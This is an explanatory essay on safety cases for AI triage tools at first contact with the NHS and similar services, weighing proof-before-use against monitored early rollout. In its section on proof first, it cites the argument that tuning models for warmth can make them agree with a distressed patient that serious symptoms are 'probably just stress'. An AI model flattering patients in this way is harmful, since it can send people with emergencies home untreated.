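# Safety cases for AI triage at patients' first contact with healthcare

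## What AI-first triage is and what a safety case must show

In AI-first triage, software instead of a person conducts the first interview with a patient and proposes or decides where the patient goes. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), a plan for evaluating such tools in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), describes triage as collecting and reviewing information to rank patients by urgency and direct them to the right service. At first contact, the aim is usually mainly to work out what kind of help the patient needs and how soon, rather than to diagnose. Clinicians call the answer a disposition. It may be an ambulance, an emergency department (A&E in Britain), a general practitioner (GP), a pharmacist or rest at home.

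Receptionists, call handlers and nurses have traditionally given that answer. Pressure on them is growing. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that GP surgeries in England received about 2.7 million requests through online forms in October 2023. Two years later the monthly figure peaked at 8.3 million, roughly three times as many. Many of those forms involve no AI, but software could conduct the first interview through any of them. A wrong disposition can lead to a patient's death, and few are recognisably wrong at the time. The dispute is over what a health service should have to show before it lets software give dispositions, and what it should monitor afterwards.

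### From chest tightness to a disposition

Martin, an invented patient, is 58, and his chest has felt tight since dinner. At nine in the evening, he reports the tightness and indigestion through his health service's app.

Triage begins with an interview, and a well-designed one checks for the most dangerous possibilities first. NHS Pathways, the question system behind England's 111 urgent-care phone line and website, starts with consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting, and with serious conditions that callers name themselves, such as a heart attack. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, sufficiently serious answers trigger an ambulance and end the questions. Otherwise, each answer determines the next question, and the questions move towards less urgent matters. Martin is awake and breathing and has not mentioned his heart, so he continues. The opening questions rule out only some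 life-threatening conditions, and much now depends on how he describes his symptoms. The website covers about 120 topics and handles one symptom at a time; the NHS tells users with several symptoms to pick the one that bothers them most. If Martin picks indigestion, he may be asked different questions than if he had picked chest pain.

The next step is to judge urgency. NHS Pathways does this by following branches to an endpoint. Australia's national helpline and online symptom checker use a probabilistic model. Healthdirect Australia's *Quality and safety of Healthdirect’s triage service statement* says the model weighs symptoms together with risk factors and medical history. Either method should also contain red flags, meaning symptoms or facts that trigger urgent care whatever else the patient reports. Chest tightness spreading to the arm is a typical red flag, but the software can act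 on it only if it asks or Martin volunteers it.

Routing is a separate step from judging urgency, although patients see the two as one. Healthdirect passes the urgency level to a separate rules engine, which matches it to services by time of day, location, government policy and each service's entry requirements. The same urgency level could therefore send Martin to his GP on a weekday morning and to a video consultation with an emergency doctor at night. A sound urgency judgement can still lead to a bad disposition if the service directory lists a clinic that has closed.

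Martin then has to act on the advice. He might wait for his wife to come home when the app has told him to call an ambulance, or drive to A&E when it has told him to take an antacid. *111 online (Get urgent help with 111 online) beta reassessment*, a UK government assessment of the 111 website, defined a disposition as covering both the care a person needs and the steps to take. The assessors wanted more research on whether people with communication or mobility impairments could follow those steps, and whether people with cognitive impairments could answer questions that call for judgement.

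The last element is the safety net, which is advice or a follow-up step that catches a patient whose first disposition was too low or whose condition worsens. It may be a line telling Martin to ring 999, the emergency number, if the pain spreads, or a call from a nurse. On the 111 website, the algorithm offers a nurse's call to patients whose answers warrant one, and patients cannot request it. The call is therefore weak protection against a disposition that was too low. If the software has mistaken Martin's heart attack for indigestion, the same mistake may keep the nurse from ringing, and he would have only the written advice and his own alarm to prompt him to seek help.

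### Kinds of tool

Older symptom checkers use fixed questions and either rules or probabilities. Their designers can write down every question, which makes them easier to inspect than newer tools, though still not easy. The government assessors noted that NHS Pathways contains too many questions to test people's understanding of each, and too many routes to test them in every context.

Chatbots built on language models, which are AI systems trained on text, let patients describe their symptoms in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. Martin can mention the indigestion, the tightness and his father's bypass operation in one sentence. Aftab's (2025) doctoral thesis from the University of York, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, lists invented statements, inconsistent outputs and high sensitivity to the wording of a question among the hazards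 of using such models in clinical care. Two people having the same heart attack might get different dispositions because one wrote "pressure" and the other wrote "wind". Vendors also combine the approaches. *Conversational Triage*, from Infermedica, the company that supplies Healthdirect's model, pairs a conversational AI with a deterministic component, which always gives the same output for the same input.

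Safety depends on who acts on the software's result as well as on how the software reasons. Some tools interview the patient and prepare a summary for a clinician, who then decides what to do. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a trial of such a tool at a GP practice in Sussex. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers and may request photos. A clinician reviews the summary, and the patient then hears back by phone or text. With this kind of tool, Martin's main danger at nine in the evening is delay, because his summary may sit unread until morning unless the tool also screens for emergencies and acts on what it finds.

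Other tools route the patient with no clinician in between. It is not always clear which kind a product is. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes an NHS App tool, due to reach every user of the app by April 2028, as either directing patients to a service or giving clinicians the information to prioritise them. These two uses need different safety arguments. Alamoudi and colleagues reasonably define AI triage to include systems with and without clinician oversight, but this means that a finding about "AI triage" may not apply to both.

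Shaw and colleagues report that fully automated AI routing is not yet widespread in the NHS and that final decisions in AI-enabled triage remain subject to human review. The 111 website has given patients dispositions automatically since 2017, but it uses a fixed algorithm. Giving that job to software whose responses nobody wrote in advance would be new.

### Two errors of unequal weight

Under-triage means assigning a less urgent disposition than the patient needs. Madhav and Rajagopalan (2026) call it one of the two most consequential failures of AI symptom checkers. Under-triage is severe when the disposition is two or more levels less urgent than needed, such as self-care for an emergency. Over-triage means assigning a more urgent disposition than the patient needs. The missed-emergency rate is the share of true emergencies that receive any disposition below "emergency", or one minus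 the tool's sensitivity for emergencies.

The table follows 1,000 invented patients, 10 of them emergencies, through an invented tool with three levels of urgency.

| What the patient needs | Tool advises emergency department | Tool advises GP | Tool advises pharmacy or home | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency department | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| GP | 20 | 355 | 15 | 390 |
| Pharmacy or home | 5 | 35 | 560 | 600 |
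| Total | 30 | 393 | 577 | 1,000 |

The tool is right for 5 + 355 + 560 = 920 patients, an overall accuracy of 92%. It under-triages 20 patients (3 + 2 + 15), two of them severely, and over-triages 60. Yet it misses 5 of the 10 emergencies, so its missed-emergency rate is 50%. Overall accuracy hardly registers this, because emergencies make up only 1% of the patients. Had the tool caught all ten, its accuracy would have been 92.5%; had it caught none, 91.5%. The entire distance between a perfect and a useless detector of emergencies comes to one percentage point. (The left-hand column also assumes that somebody knows what each patient needed. In real studies that judgement, called the reference standard, is itself open to argument.)

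Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, even though some mistakes harm patients far more than others. Someone sent to A&E needlessly loses an evening and takes up a clinician's time. If the tool sends home a patient who is having a heart attack, that patient may go into cardiac arrest there. Each minute of delay before defibrillation then cuts the chance of survival by 10%, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022), a plan for a study of emergency calls.

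Let *M* be the harm of missing an emergency, *U* the harm of an unnecessary trip to the emergency department, and *p* the chance that a patient is an emergency. Sending the patient is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*U*, which is the same as *p* > *U*/(*U* + *M*). Suppose, for illustration, that one missed emergency is as bad as 99 unnecessary trips. The threshold is then 1%, and a tool should send anyone whose risk exceeds it. Counting only these two harms, the tool in the table scores 5 × 99 for its misses plus 25 for its unnecessary referrals, or 520. A more cautious tool that missed one emergency and sent 150 people unnecessarily would score 249, less than half the harm. But its overall accuracy would be lower, at about 80% if the extra referrals came from patients whom the first tool had placed correctly.

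Sending all 1,000 patients to the emergency department would reduce the missed-emergency rate to zero, but 990 of them would make the trip unnecessarily. With the same illustrative weights, the total harm would be 990, the same as for sending nobody. The real result would probably be worse, because *U* does not stay fixed. If a department expects 30 patients and receives 1,000, the ten emergencies have to wait in the crowd, and somebody has to triage all the patients again in a more expensive setting.

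A missed-emergency rate is hard to interpret without the over-triage rate. Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111 may over-triage as a precaution when information is limited, and they want evaluators to measure the effect on demand as well as accuracy. *NHS 111 online hits one million triage since 2017 launch* (Digital Health News, 2019) reports that 24.7% of journeys through the 111 website ended with an instruction to ring 999 or go to A&E, and about 13% ended in self-care. At that rate, about 247,000 of every million journeys end with an emergency instruction, and a shift of a few percentage points in either direction would affect tens of thousands of people.

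### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted it after disasters of their own (Sujan and Habli, 2021, *Safety cases for digital health innovations*).

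A safety case has three parts. The claim states what is safe, for whom and where, such as "this app is acceptably safe for adults with new symptoms in a region with a night-time nurse service". The argument connects the claim to the evidence, usually one hazard at a time. For a heart attack that the patient reports as indigestion, for example, it would have to explain why the app's questions, red flags and safety net reduce the risk enough. The evidence supports each step of the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts it into several kinds, including tests of the system's behaviour, comparisons with benchmarks, structured expert judgement where data are incomplete, and records from real operation. Aftab writes that readers may not understand the evidence without an argument, and that the argument is meaningless without solid evidence.

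A safety case depends on how and where the system is used. If a region closes its night-time nurse service, the safety case for its triage app changes even if the app stays the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which covers advanced AI systems in general, argues that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system's retirement. It objects to cases that rely on a developer having found no problems at release.

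An accuracy study can supply evidence for a safety case but cannot replace one, because an accurate system may not bring the expected benefit. AI has been tested on emergency calls, where operators fail to recognise around a quarter of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues describe a Danish study of past calls in which an AI system recognised cardiac arrest faster and more accurately than the operators had, and a Swedish study that confirmed the finding. A Danish trial then tested the system alongside operators on live calls. The system again outperformed them, but its help did not significantly improve their recognition of cardiac arrest. The trial did not investigate why. The operators may have lost trust in the system because of too many false alarms, or they may already have been too good to improve much.

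There is little evidence even on the accuracy of AI triage in general practice. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage, of which 19 used real patient data from emergency departments or hospitals. The other three concerned primary care, but they relied on written cases or interviews and did not test AI triage on real patients.

A licence, by contrast, is a regulator's permission to operate. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* explains that where the law requires safety cases, the regulator reads the case and either grants a licence or asks for further assessment or risk reduction. Much medical device regulation relies instead on compliance with standards, and Sujan and Habli complain that it seldom requires anyone to explain why the evidence shows that a device is safe. They compare a safety case to the discussion section of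 a research paper, which weighs the results and states their limits. Complying with regulation can fall far short of making such an argument. Older guidance from the UK's medical device regulator, *Appendix 1 symptom checkers*, classified software by its function, regardless of how many emergencies it missed. Software that only signposted users to care, telling them to see a GP or go to A&E, was unlikely to count as a medical device, and symptom checkers that did count went into the lowest risk class unless they allowed direct diagnosis.

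Approval of a product also does not show that a particular clinic can use it safely. England's clinical safety standards therefore require the organisation deploying a system to assess the risks in its own setting, in addition to the manufacturer's safety case, as the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* sets out.

Sujan and Habli found no conclusive evidence that safety cases improve outcomes, partly because the disasters they are meant to prevent are so rare. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and the review that followed criticised a tick-box approach to safety. Healthcare also has no agreed standard of acceptable risk. Developers could use a safety case to report, for example, that their tool misses one emergency in twenty and to explain why they think that tolerable, but the safety case cannot settle whether they are right, or how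 sure anyone must be of the figure before the first patient uses the tool.

People take three positions on that problem. Some think software should not route patients until prospective studies of real patients have shown that it rarely misses emergencies. Others would start sooner, under close monitoring, arguing that human triage also misses emergencies and that patients who cannot get through to anyone also come to harm. A third group would let software conduct the interview but keep a clinician involved in every routing decision.

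## The case for requiring prospective proof before use

People who want proof before use usually grant that language models know a great deal of medicine. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, make the fullest recent case for proof first, and they accept that models pass licensing examinations and rival physicians on hard diagnostic problems. They doubt that a model acts safely when a patient has told it too little. Until somebody shows that it does, they would not let one triage patients without a clinician. (Eight of the thirteen authors work at a company, Atman Labs. They declare no conflict of interest.)

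### Unequal costs and missing facts

Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that it was the worst of her life, or that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase. Those facts are red flags for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill quickly. The tool never asks about either one. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and assigns her to routine follow-up, although it has not misread anything she said.

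This example uses invented numbers to show why the missing question matters so much. Suppose 1,000 people report only a headache since yesterday, and 5 of them have a bleed. If everyone were asked whether the pain peaked within seconds, 4 of those 5 would say yes, and so would 50 of the other 995. As in the earlier illustration, one missed emergency counts as much as 99 unnecessary trips.

| What the tool does | Bleeds missed | Unnecessary trips | Total harm |
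|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sends nobody, because a bleed is unlikely | 5 | 0 | 495 |
| Sends everybody | 0 | 995 | 995 |
| Asks about the onset and sends those who say yes | 1 | 50 | 149 |

Asking the question does less than a third of the harm of sending nobody to hospital, although it gives the right answer for fewer patients. Even among the patients who say yes, only 4 in 54 (about 7%) have a bleed, so a tool that acted on the most likely diagnosis would send them all home. With these weights, the threshold for sending someone to hospital is a 1% chance of a bleed, so all 54 should go.

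Before the question, each patient's risk is 0.5%, which is below the threshold, so the whole gain comes from asking. Sivanathan and colleagues therefore treat triage as a sequence of decisions, in which the tool repeatedly chooses between giving a disposition and asking another question. It should look for the question whose answer would most change what happens next, though this rule can fail when no single answer would be decisive but two together would. A tool that treats the woman's silence about the onset as a "no" puts her risk at 0.1%, so it doesn't ask.

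Sivanathan and colleagues trace the danger to how developers train language models. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the most probable way, and later tuning teaches it to give answers that people like. They argue that neither stage penalizes the model for missing an emergency or teaches it to notice what a patient has left out. Tuning for warmth may increase the danger by making the model more likely to agree with a distressed patient who says their symptoms are probably just stress.

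Supporters of this requirement cite Auger and Scott's test of language models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With complete histories, the models diagnosed 97.5% of cases correctly. When the histories held only 20% of the information, the models recognised that they could not yet decide in just 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2%, and they did not consider a wider range of diagnoses. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) summarises similar results from 2025, in which models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or revise decisions as new details emerged.

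The claim about training is the weakest step in the argument. A developer can add a questioning routine to a model or reward the model in training for catching emergencies. In a randomised study of 13,917 people, cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, AI agents that conducted a systematic symptom interview before committing to a diagnosis did better than agents that let the user lead. In other research, prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by as much as 11.3%. A model's training therefore does not establish how the finished tool will treat a reticent patient, so the tool has to be tested.

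### Why test scores do not license use

A tool can do well on most existing tests without having to get the relevant facts from a patient. These tests use vignettes, which are written patient cases in which a clinician has already gathered the facts and put them in order. According to *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers*, vignettes are good for comparing tools, but only studies in the intended setting can show how a tool functions there. Real patients also do things that test writers don't plan for. For example, a Norfolk GP's patient used an online change-of-address form to report vomiting blood all weekend, according to The Spectator Australia's *Why GPs are reluctant about online booking* (2025).

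Studies with real patients can leave out the dangerous cases too. AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, took histories from 100 urgent-care patients, but clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and a physician supervised every conversation. Sivanathan and colleagues call this responsible design for a feasibility study, but it also meant the study could not measure how often AMIE misses emergencies. Another study they discuss tested software that diagnoses primary care patients on its own. Its first-choice diagnosis agreed with the clinician's 96.3% of the time, but that figure covered only the cases in which the software's confidence was high enough, and agreement on the others was 87.0%.

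Very few prospective studies, which enrol real patients and then record how a tool performs, have tested triage tools in primary care. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four published since 2015. All four tested rule-based tools or decision trees, not tools built on machine learning or language models. The patient-safety specialist Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, calls real-world triage the "litmus test" for such tools and advises patients not to use public language models for triage in the meantime.

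### Use ahead of evidence

Calls for proof predate today's chatbots. In 2018 the Glasgow GP McCartney complained in *AI in medicine must be rigorously tested* that the NHS was piloting Babylon's triage app with hardly any public evidence that it worked. When McCartney asked for the evidence behind Babylon's symptom checker for children, the company declined to answer.

Critics see the same order of events in the spread of online request forms through English general practice. The government has committed more than £240 million to the model, and GPs' contracts now require them to keep online access open from 8 a.m. to 6.30 p.m. The blogger amcunningham72 writes in *Digital Triage in General Practice* that the model became national policy "before the evidence base was established". Rebecca Payne, a GP and researcher at Oxford, made the narrower complaint to the GP magazine Pulse that the tools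 were compulsory but practices did not necessarily get the support to introduce them. Her research found that serious harm was rare. Staff read most of these forms and decide what happens next, so the episode is a precedent for how the NHS introduces a new form of first contact, but little evidence of how safely software would triage patients.

The AI triage tool in the NHS App is a closer case. It should reach 200,000 patients in its first year. The government cited a trial at a Sussex practice that cut phone queues by 29%, but that figure had not been independently published when The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026) appeared. Even if the figure is right, it measures queues, not missed emergencies. The independent evaluation by Shaw and colleagues, which is meant to inform the policy, should finish at the end of January 2027, almost seven months after the announcement.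 It will use interviews, workshops and a literature review to examine how services adopt AI triage, and will not count missed emergencies. The first year could still supply much of the missing evidence if the NHS ran it as a trial, because patients without the tool would form a comparison group that will no longer exist once every user has it.

Consumer products have moved faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it. The first independent safety evaluation came out in late February and found that the product under-triaged more than half of emergencies in vignettes. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls for continuing independent evaluation because developers keep updating the models. Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who took no part in the study, says that such evaluation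 "should be routine, not optional". The researchers do not tell people to abandon these tools, and continuing evaluation is compatible with early use. Model updates also make it harder to argue for proof first, since a year-long trial may end with evidence about a model no longer in use.

### The evidence that holders would require

Different authors stress different items. Put together, their demands are these:

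- Developers should first pass tests with missing information. Sivanathan and colleagues want simulated patients who withhold facts, and scores that punish missed emergencies heavily but also count needless referrals, so that a tool cannot pass by sending everyone to hospital. The simulator needs checking as well. Clinicians should be unable to tell its transcripts from real ones, rare emergencies should turn up as often as they do in life, and its scores should predict results with real patients.
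- The evaluators should be independent of the company that makes the tool.
- The study should enrol real patients, in the setting where the service will use the tool. Alamoudi and colleagues, in their earlier article on AI triage in general practice, ask for trials that randomise whole practices. Where that is impossible, they would compare trends before and after the tool's arrival with trends at matched practices.
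- Researchers should follow patients to the outcome, by linking triage records to later hospital visits and diagnoses. None of the four prospective studies assessed adverse events.
- Results should be broken down by age, ethnicity, language and deprivation. In an invented example from the same article, a tool detects 90% of urgent cases among white patients in the least deprived areas and 69% among minority-ethnic patients in the most deprived. Across all four groups in the example the figure is 83%, which looks respectable and hides the gap.
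- Publication should come before rollout, while the health service can still change its mind.

Meeting these demands need not put patients at risk from an untested tool. In one of the four prospective studies, Canadian researchers had patients use a symptom checker on a tablet in the waiting room and compared its advice with a physician's triage. The patients were already at the clinic, so nobody's care depended on the tablet. A study like this can measure wrong dispositions but cannot show what people do with the advice at home, so people who hold this view also want trials.

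Trials of triage are feasible, and their results can be surprising. amcunningham72 points to ESTEEM, a randomised trial of telephone triage in general practice published in 2014. Triage seemed safe, but it increased total contacts by 33% and did not reduce clinicians' workload.

### The harm of waiting

Waiting for proof also harms people. In *Online consultation is a 'game-changer' for general practice*, McManners (2025) recalls that in September 2021 waits for routine appointments at his surgery were heading beyond two weeks and callers swamped the phone lines. In February 2026, practices that made little use of online forms answered only 52% of the calls they received between 8 and 10 in the morning, according to amcunningham72's analysis of NHS data. A caller with a heart attack who gives up in that queue has in effect been told to stay at home without being asked any questions. Pulse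 reported that Liz Clow, NHS England's digital products director, has argued that the NHS "cannot keep trying to solve the challenge of demand" by familiar means.

Some evidence suggests that easier access matters. Among the most deprived fifth of practices, those that used online forms heavily detected 50.4% of cancers through urgent referral, compared with 48.5% at those that used them little. The difference is small, and well-run practices may simply be more likely to adopt the forms. But if easier access explains the difference, each year of delay means that some patients are diagnosed later than they could have been.

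Supporters of requiring proof first reply that a new system's harms are concentrated and often hidden. Shorter queues help almost everyone a little, and managers can measure the change within a week. Missed emergencies harm a few people, probably those with unusual symptoms or those who describe them in a second language. If Martin takes an antacid on the app's advice and dies in the night, his death certificate will record a heart attack, and perhaps nobody will check the app's questions. Safety investigators think harm from online forms is probably under-reported even now. Software can also repeat one fault across a whole country, whereas a receptionist's mistakes affect only one surgery.

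This reply is only partly convincing, because the harms of the old system are just as hard to see. No record shows what happened to callers who hung up. A better reply is that patients can have easier access without software making the decisions. The cancer figures come from practices where staff handle the forms. A service could open such forms to everyone and have the software propose dispositions that nobody acts on until a study has checked them. Staff would still have to read the forms, though, and practices with heavy online use dealt with 8.4 contacts per 1,000 patients between 8 and 10 in the morning, compared with 6.0 at practices with light use. If staff cannot keep up, patients will wait for a reply to their form instead of waiting on the phone.

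### Findings that would weaken the view

Some of the evidence that Sivanathan and colleagues cite comes from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The central worry would be less serious if current models asked more questions and escalated more readily when given sparser histories. Good results in real patients would reduce it further, and the few available for rule-based tools are partly encouraging. The Canadian symptom checker caught all 10 emergencies in its study. In Finland, researchers individually reviewed 21 critical assessments by another tool and found none that had compromised a patient's safety. However, ten emergencies are too few to establish much, and neither tool used a language model.

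Similar results from larger studies of language models would satisfy the demand for proof. Showing that the demand is excessive would take different findings. If scores on simulated patients reliably predicted results with real ones, a few weeks of simulation could replace much of a trial. If receptionists, call handlers and nurses missed at least as many emergencies as the software, requiring proof only for the software would shield an equal or worse system from comparison; Shaw and colleagues say this question needs more research. If monitoring could find missed emergencies within days, a service could start with a few patients and stop before many were harmed.

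## The case for early use under monitoring

Supporters of early use compare AI triage with what patients do now. Martin's surgery is shut at nine in the evening, so without an app he could ring 111, search online, ask a chatbot, or wait until morning and join the phone queue, where a receptionist might answer. Supporters argue that a health service may let software triage patients once it is probably no worse than these alternatives, provided that the service starts small, monitors the software closely and is ready to stop. Officials and companies each make parts of this argument, and a US pilot that admits devices before full authorisation rests on similar reasoning.

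### Counting the callers who give up

An AI triage tool could miss a larger share of emergencies than call handlers do and still reduce the number missed. Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency and try their GP surgery first. Call handlers speak to 700 of them and miss 15% of their emergencies, or 105. The other 300 give up, and half of them don't seek urgent care, which brings the total missed to 255. If all 1,000 used a new tool that missed 20%, the total would be 200.

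| Arrangement | Missed among the 700 who would get through | Missed among the 300 who would give up | Total missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phone only | 105 | 150 | 255 |
| Tool replaces the phone | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Tool serves only those who cannot get through | 105 | 60 | 165 |

The tool is worse than the staff at the same task, but replacing the phone with it still prevents 55 misses. Adding the tool and keeping the phone prevents 90, which is a good reason to leave the older routes open.

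At these rates, replacing the phone does harm if fewer than one caller in seven gives up. Surgeries rarely know which of the callers who give up had an emergency, and the miss rate of real staff is also uncertain. The example therefore shows that early use could be safer than waiting, and which numbers are needed to check whether it is.

### People already ask chatbots

Patients can consult AI even if their health service is not allowed to use it. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. That figure is for ChatGPT as a whole, not specifically for ChatGPT Health, the separate product that can draw on a user's medical records. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), that product opened in January to a small group of early users, and people in Britain were not eligible.

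By July, ChatGPT's health audience had grown from 230 million people a week to more than 300 million, and OpenAI was opening the health features to adults across the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) also reports that early testers held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated product, so a safeguard that existed only inside it would have missed most of them. Neither announcement includes the number of people who use the health product itself. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* reports more than 50 million health questions a day across the company's consumer products. The companies produced all these figures themselves while launching health products.

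Most of these conversations are not triage. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, classified more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and about 40% sought general information. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, think one in five is a lower bound, because some people with a personal worry ask a general question. If ChatGPT's users behave similarly, perhaps 8 million of its 40 million daily health users ask about a personal symptom or condition. This rough estimate includes people managing an illness they already know about.

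Personal questions about symptoms rose in the evening and at night. OpenAI similarly reports that seven in ten American health conversations take place outside 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., which is not far above the share of about 63% expected if people asked at a steady rate around the clock. Still, many people evidently ask when their doctor's office is closed.

Supporters argue that the alternative to an NHS tool is often a general chatbot whose advice no health service follows up. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but patients can still enter their symptoms. An NHS tool could at least ask about red-flag symptoms and pass the answers to a clinician.

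This argument establishes demand but provides little evidence about safety. People may follow an NHS tool's advice more readily than a chatbot's, which would make the tool's mistakes more dangerous. They also may not switch from chatbots to the NHS tool. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* cites a Health Foundation survey in which 49% of the public were willing to use the NHS App's triage feature.

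### Data that only use can supply

Small studies contain few emergencies. The Canadian waiting-room study, for example, had ten. If 200,000 patients each used a tool once and 1% had an emergency, a health service would see 2,000 emergencies. Use on that scale would also reveal unusual combinations of symptoms, and unusual ways of describing them, that no test writer had imagined.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives an example of learning from live use. Automated monitors look for factual errors in the chatbot's health replies, and the share of replies with at least one flagged error fell by 71% in two months. No trial could have examined billions of messages a week. However, a reply that told Martin to take an antacid might contain no factual error, so the monitors could pass it.

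OpenAI also asked physicians to compare its model's replies with replies that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The reviewers found that the model missed red flags or a needed referral less often than the physicians did. This finding bears more directly on triage and counts in favour of the newer models. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and its reviewers judged written replies without following patients to see who had needed an ambulance.

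A health service can compare its tool's triage decisions with later hospital records, and it can introduce the tool in some places and not others. ISRCTN, a registry of clinical studies, lists a study of Patchs, an online request system that English practices already use. Twenty practices add an AI triage feature and twenty continue without it. The researchers compare how long urgent and emergency requests take to complete in the two groups, before and after the feature is introduced. The registry entry has no results yet. The study could show that the feature gets urgent patients seen sooner, but completion times won't show how many emergencies it misses.

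### The NHS App rollout

NHS England is already acting on much of this reasoning. Its tool, My NHS GP, had its first trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural Sussex practice that serves 23,000 patients across four sites. NHS England has not published how many of them used the tool. Clinicians reviewed the app's summaries before the practice replied.

In July 2026 NHS England reported that 29% fewer people were queuing on the phone and that patient satisfaction had held steady. It did not report on missed emergencies or any other measure of whether patients went to the right place. Pulse points out that NHS England also did not say whether demand had moved from the phone to online requests or whether the practice's total workload had fallen. If 29 of every 100 people in a phone queue use the app instead, the queue shrinks by 29%, but the practice still has 100 requests to handle.

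NHS England called the trial a success and plans to extend the tool to more than 200,000 further patients within 12 months and to every user of the app by April 2028. HTN reports that the first expansion will be in London. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways. Three in four people in England have the app, according to Clow and Hope's *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, so the expansion is large. The announcement gives a date for each stage but no safety result that the tool must achieve before the next stage begins.

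Little has come out since. The local health authority, NHS Surrey and Sussex ICB, repeats the national figures in *AI tool trialled in Sussex among those accelerated by the NHS*. In October, Pkhakadze's *NHS AI Triage Deployment Will Affect Millions* (2026) still described the details of clinical validation and equity safeguards as unclear. NHS England does not appear to have published further trial results by early December. The independent evaluation by Shaw and colleagues will propose a way to monitor such tools, but the London stage will be about half over when the evaluation finishes in January.

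The finished tool may also differ from the one in the trial. Clow and Hope, presenting NHS England's plans in spring 2026, promised that AI-assisted triage would include clinical review. But their illustration leaves little time for it. Alex, an invented 39-year-old who recently gave up smoking, has had a cough for four weeks. Within a few minutes, the app asks him some questions, refers him for diagnostic tests and prompts him to book them. The illustration is an early prototype and may never become a product. But if NHS England removes the review, the Wealden Ridge trial will provide little evidence about the new version, because clinicians in the trial could correct the tool's mistakes.

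### Smart Triage

Smart Triage, from the British company Rapid Health, already handles most requests without manual triage. It assesses patients' answers and lets them book an appointment immediately. iatroX's *Rapid Health Smart Triage Review (2026)*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, says that about 91% of requests need no manual triage. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* says that more than a million patients can use Smart Triage through the app, though this figure counts people with access, not people who have used it.

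The product is less novel than the word "AI" in its publicity suggests. Rapid Health (2026) describes pre-defined clinical logic, maintained centrally by the company, that practices cannot change. In this respect the product resembles the 111 website more than a language model. But practices can change the rules that match its results to local services and appointments, so two practices could send the same patient to different places.

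Average waits for an appointment reportedly fell from 11 days to 3, and calls at peak hours fell by 47%. The Accelerator, which publicises these figures, also supports Rapid Health through its fellowship scheme. The fall in waiting times comes from a single practice, The Groves Medical Centre in Surrey and south-west London. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* reports that the consultancy Unity Insights carried out the evaluation and that Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional innovation network, paid for it. The evaluation covered only the first five months of use, from October 2023 to February 2024.

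The Accelerator's results also cover triage time and the satisfaction of patients and clinicians, but they do not include a missed-emergency rate. This weakens the claim that use at scale supplies the data needed to assess safety. Practices already record calls and appointments, so figures on access take little extra work to produce. To measure missed emergencies, somebody has to trace patients after the software has sent them elsewhere, and a wider rollout does not ensure that anyone does this.

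### Whether shorter queues are evidence of safety

Critics object that all these results concern access, and that queues also get shorter when a tool wrongly tells people to stay at home. Clow and Hope write that 40% of the people who go to a GP or A&E could be served effectively elsewhere, and they want the app to divert avoidable demand safely. A tool that diverted the wrong 40% would shorten queues just as much, at least until those patients got sicker and came back.

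The best reply is that access is part of safety. In the invented region above, 150 of the 255 missed emergencies were among people who never got through to anyone. A shorter phone queue could help such callers even if they never open the app. This partly answers the concern in The Next Web about patients whom a digital service leaves behind. Where a clinician reviews every summary, as at Wealden Ridge, they also have a chance to catch the software's errors.

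That reply justifies a small rollout with clinical review, but not a national deadline. It depends on the prediction that people with emergencies will reach treatment sooner, which nobody has yet checked in these services. A shorter phone queue would not confirm this, but NHS England could test it by running the London stage as a trial and publishing the results before expanding further.

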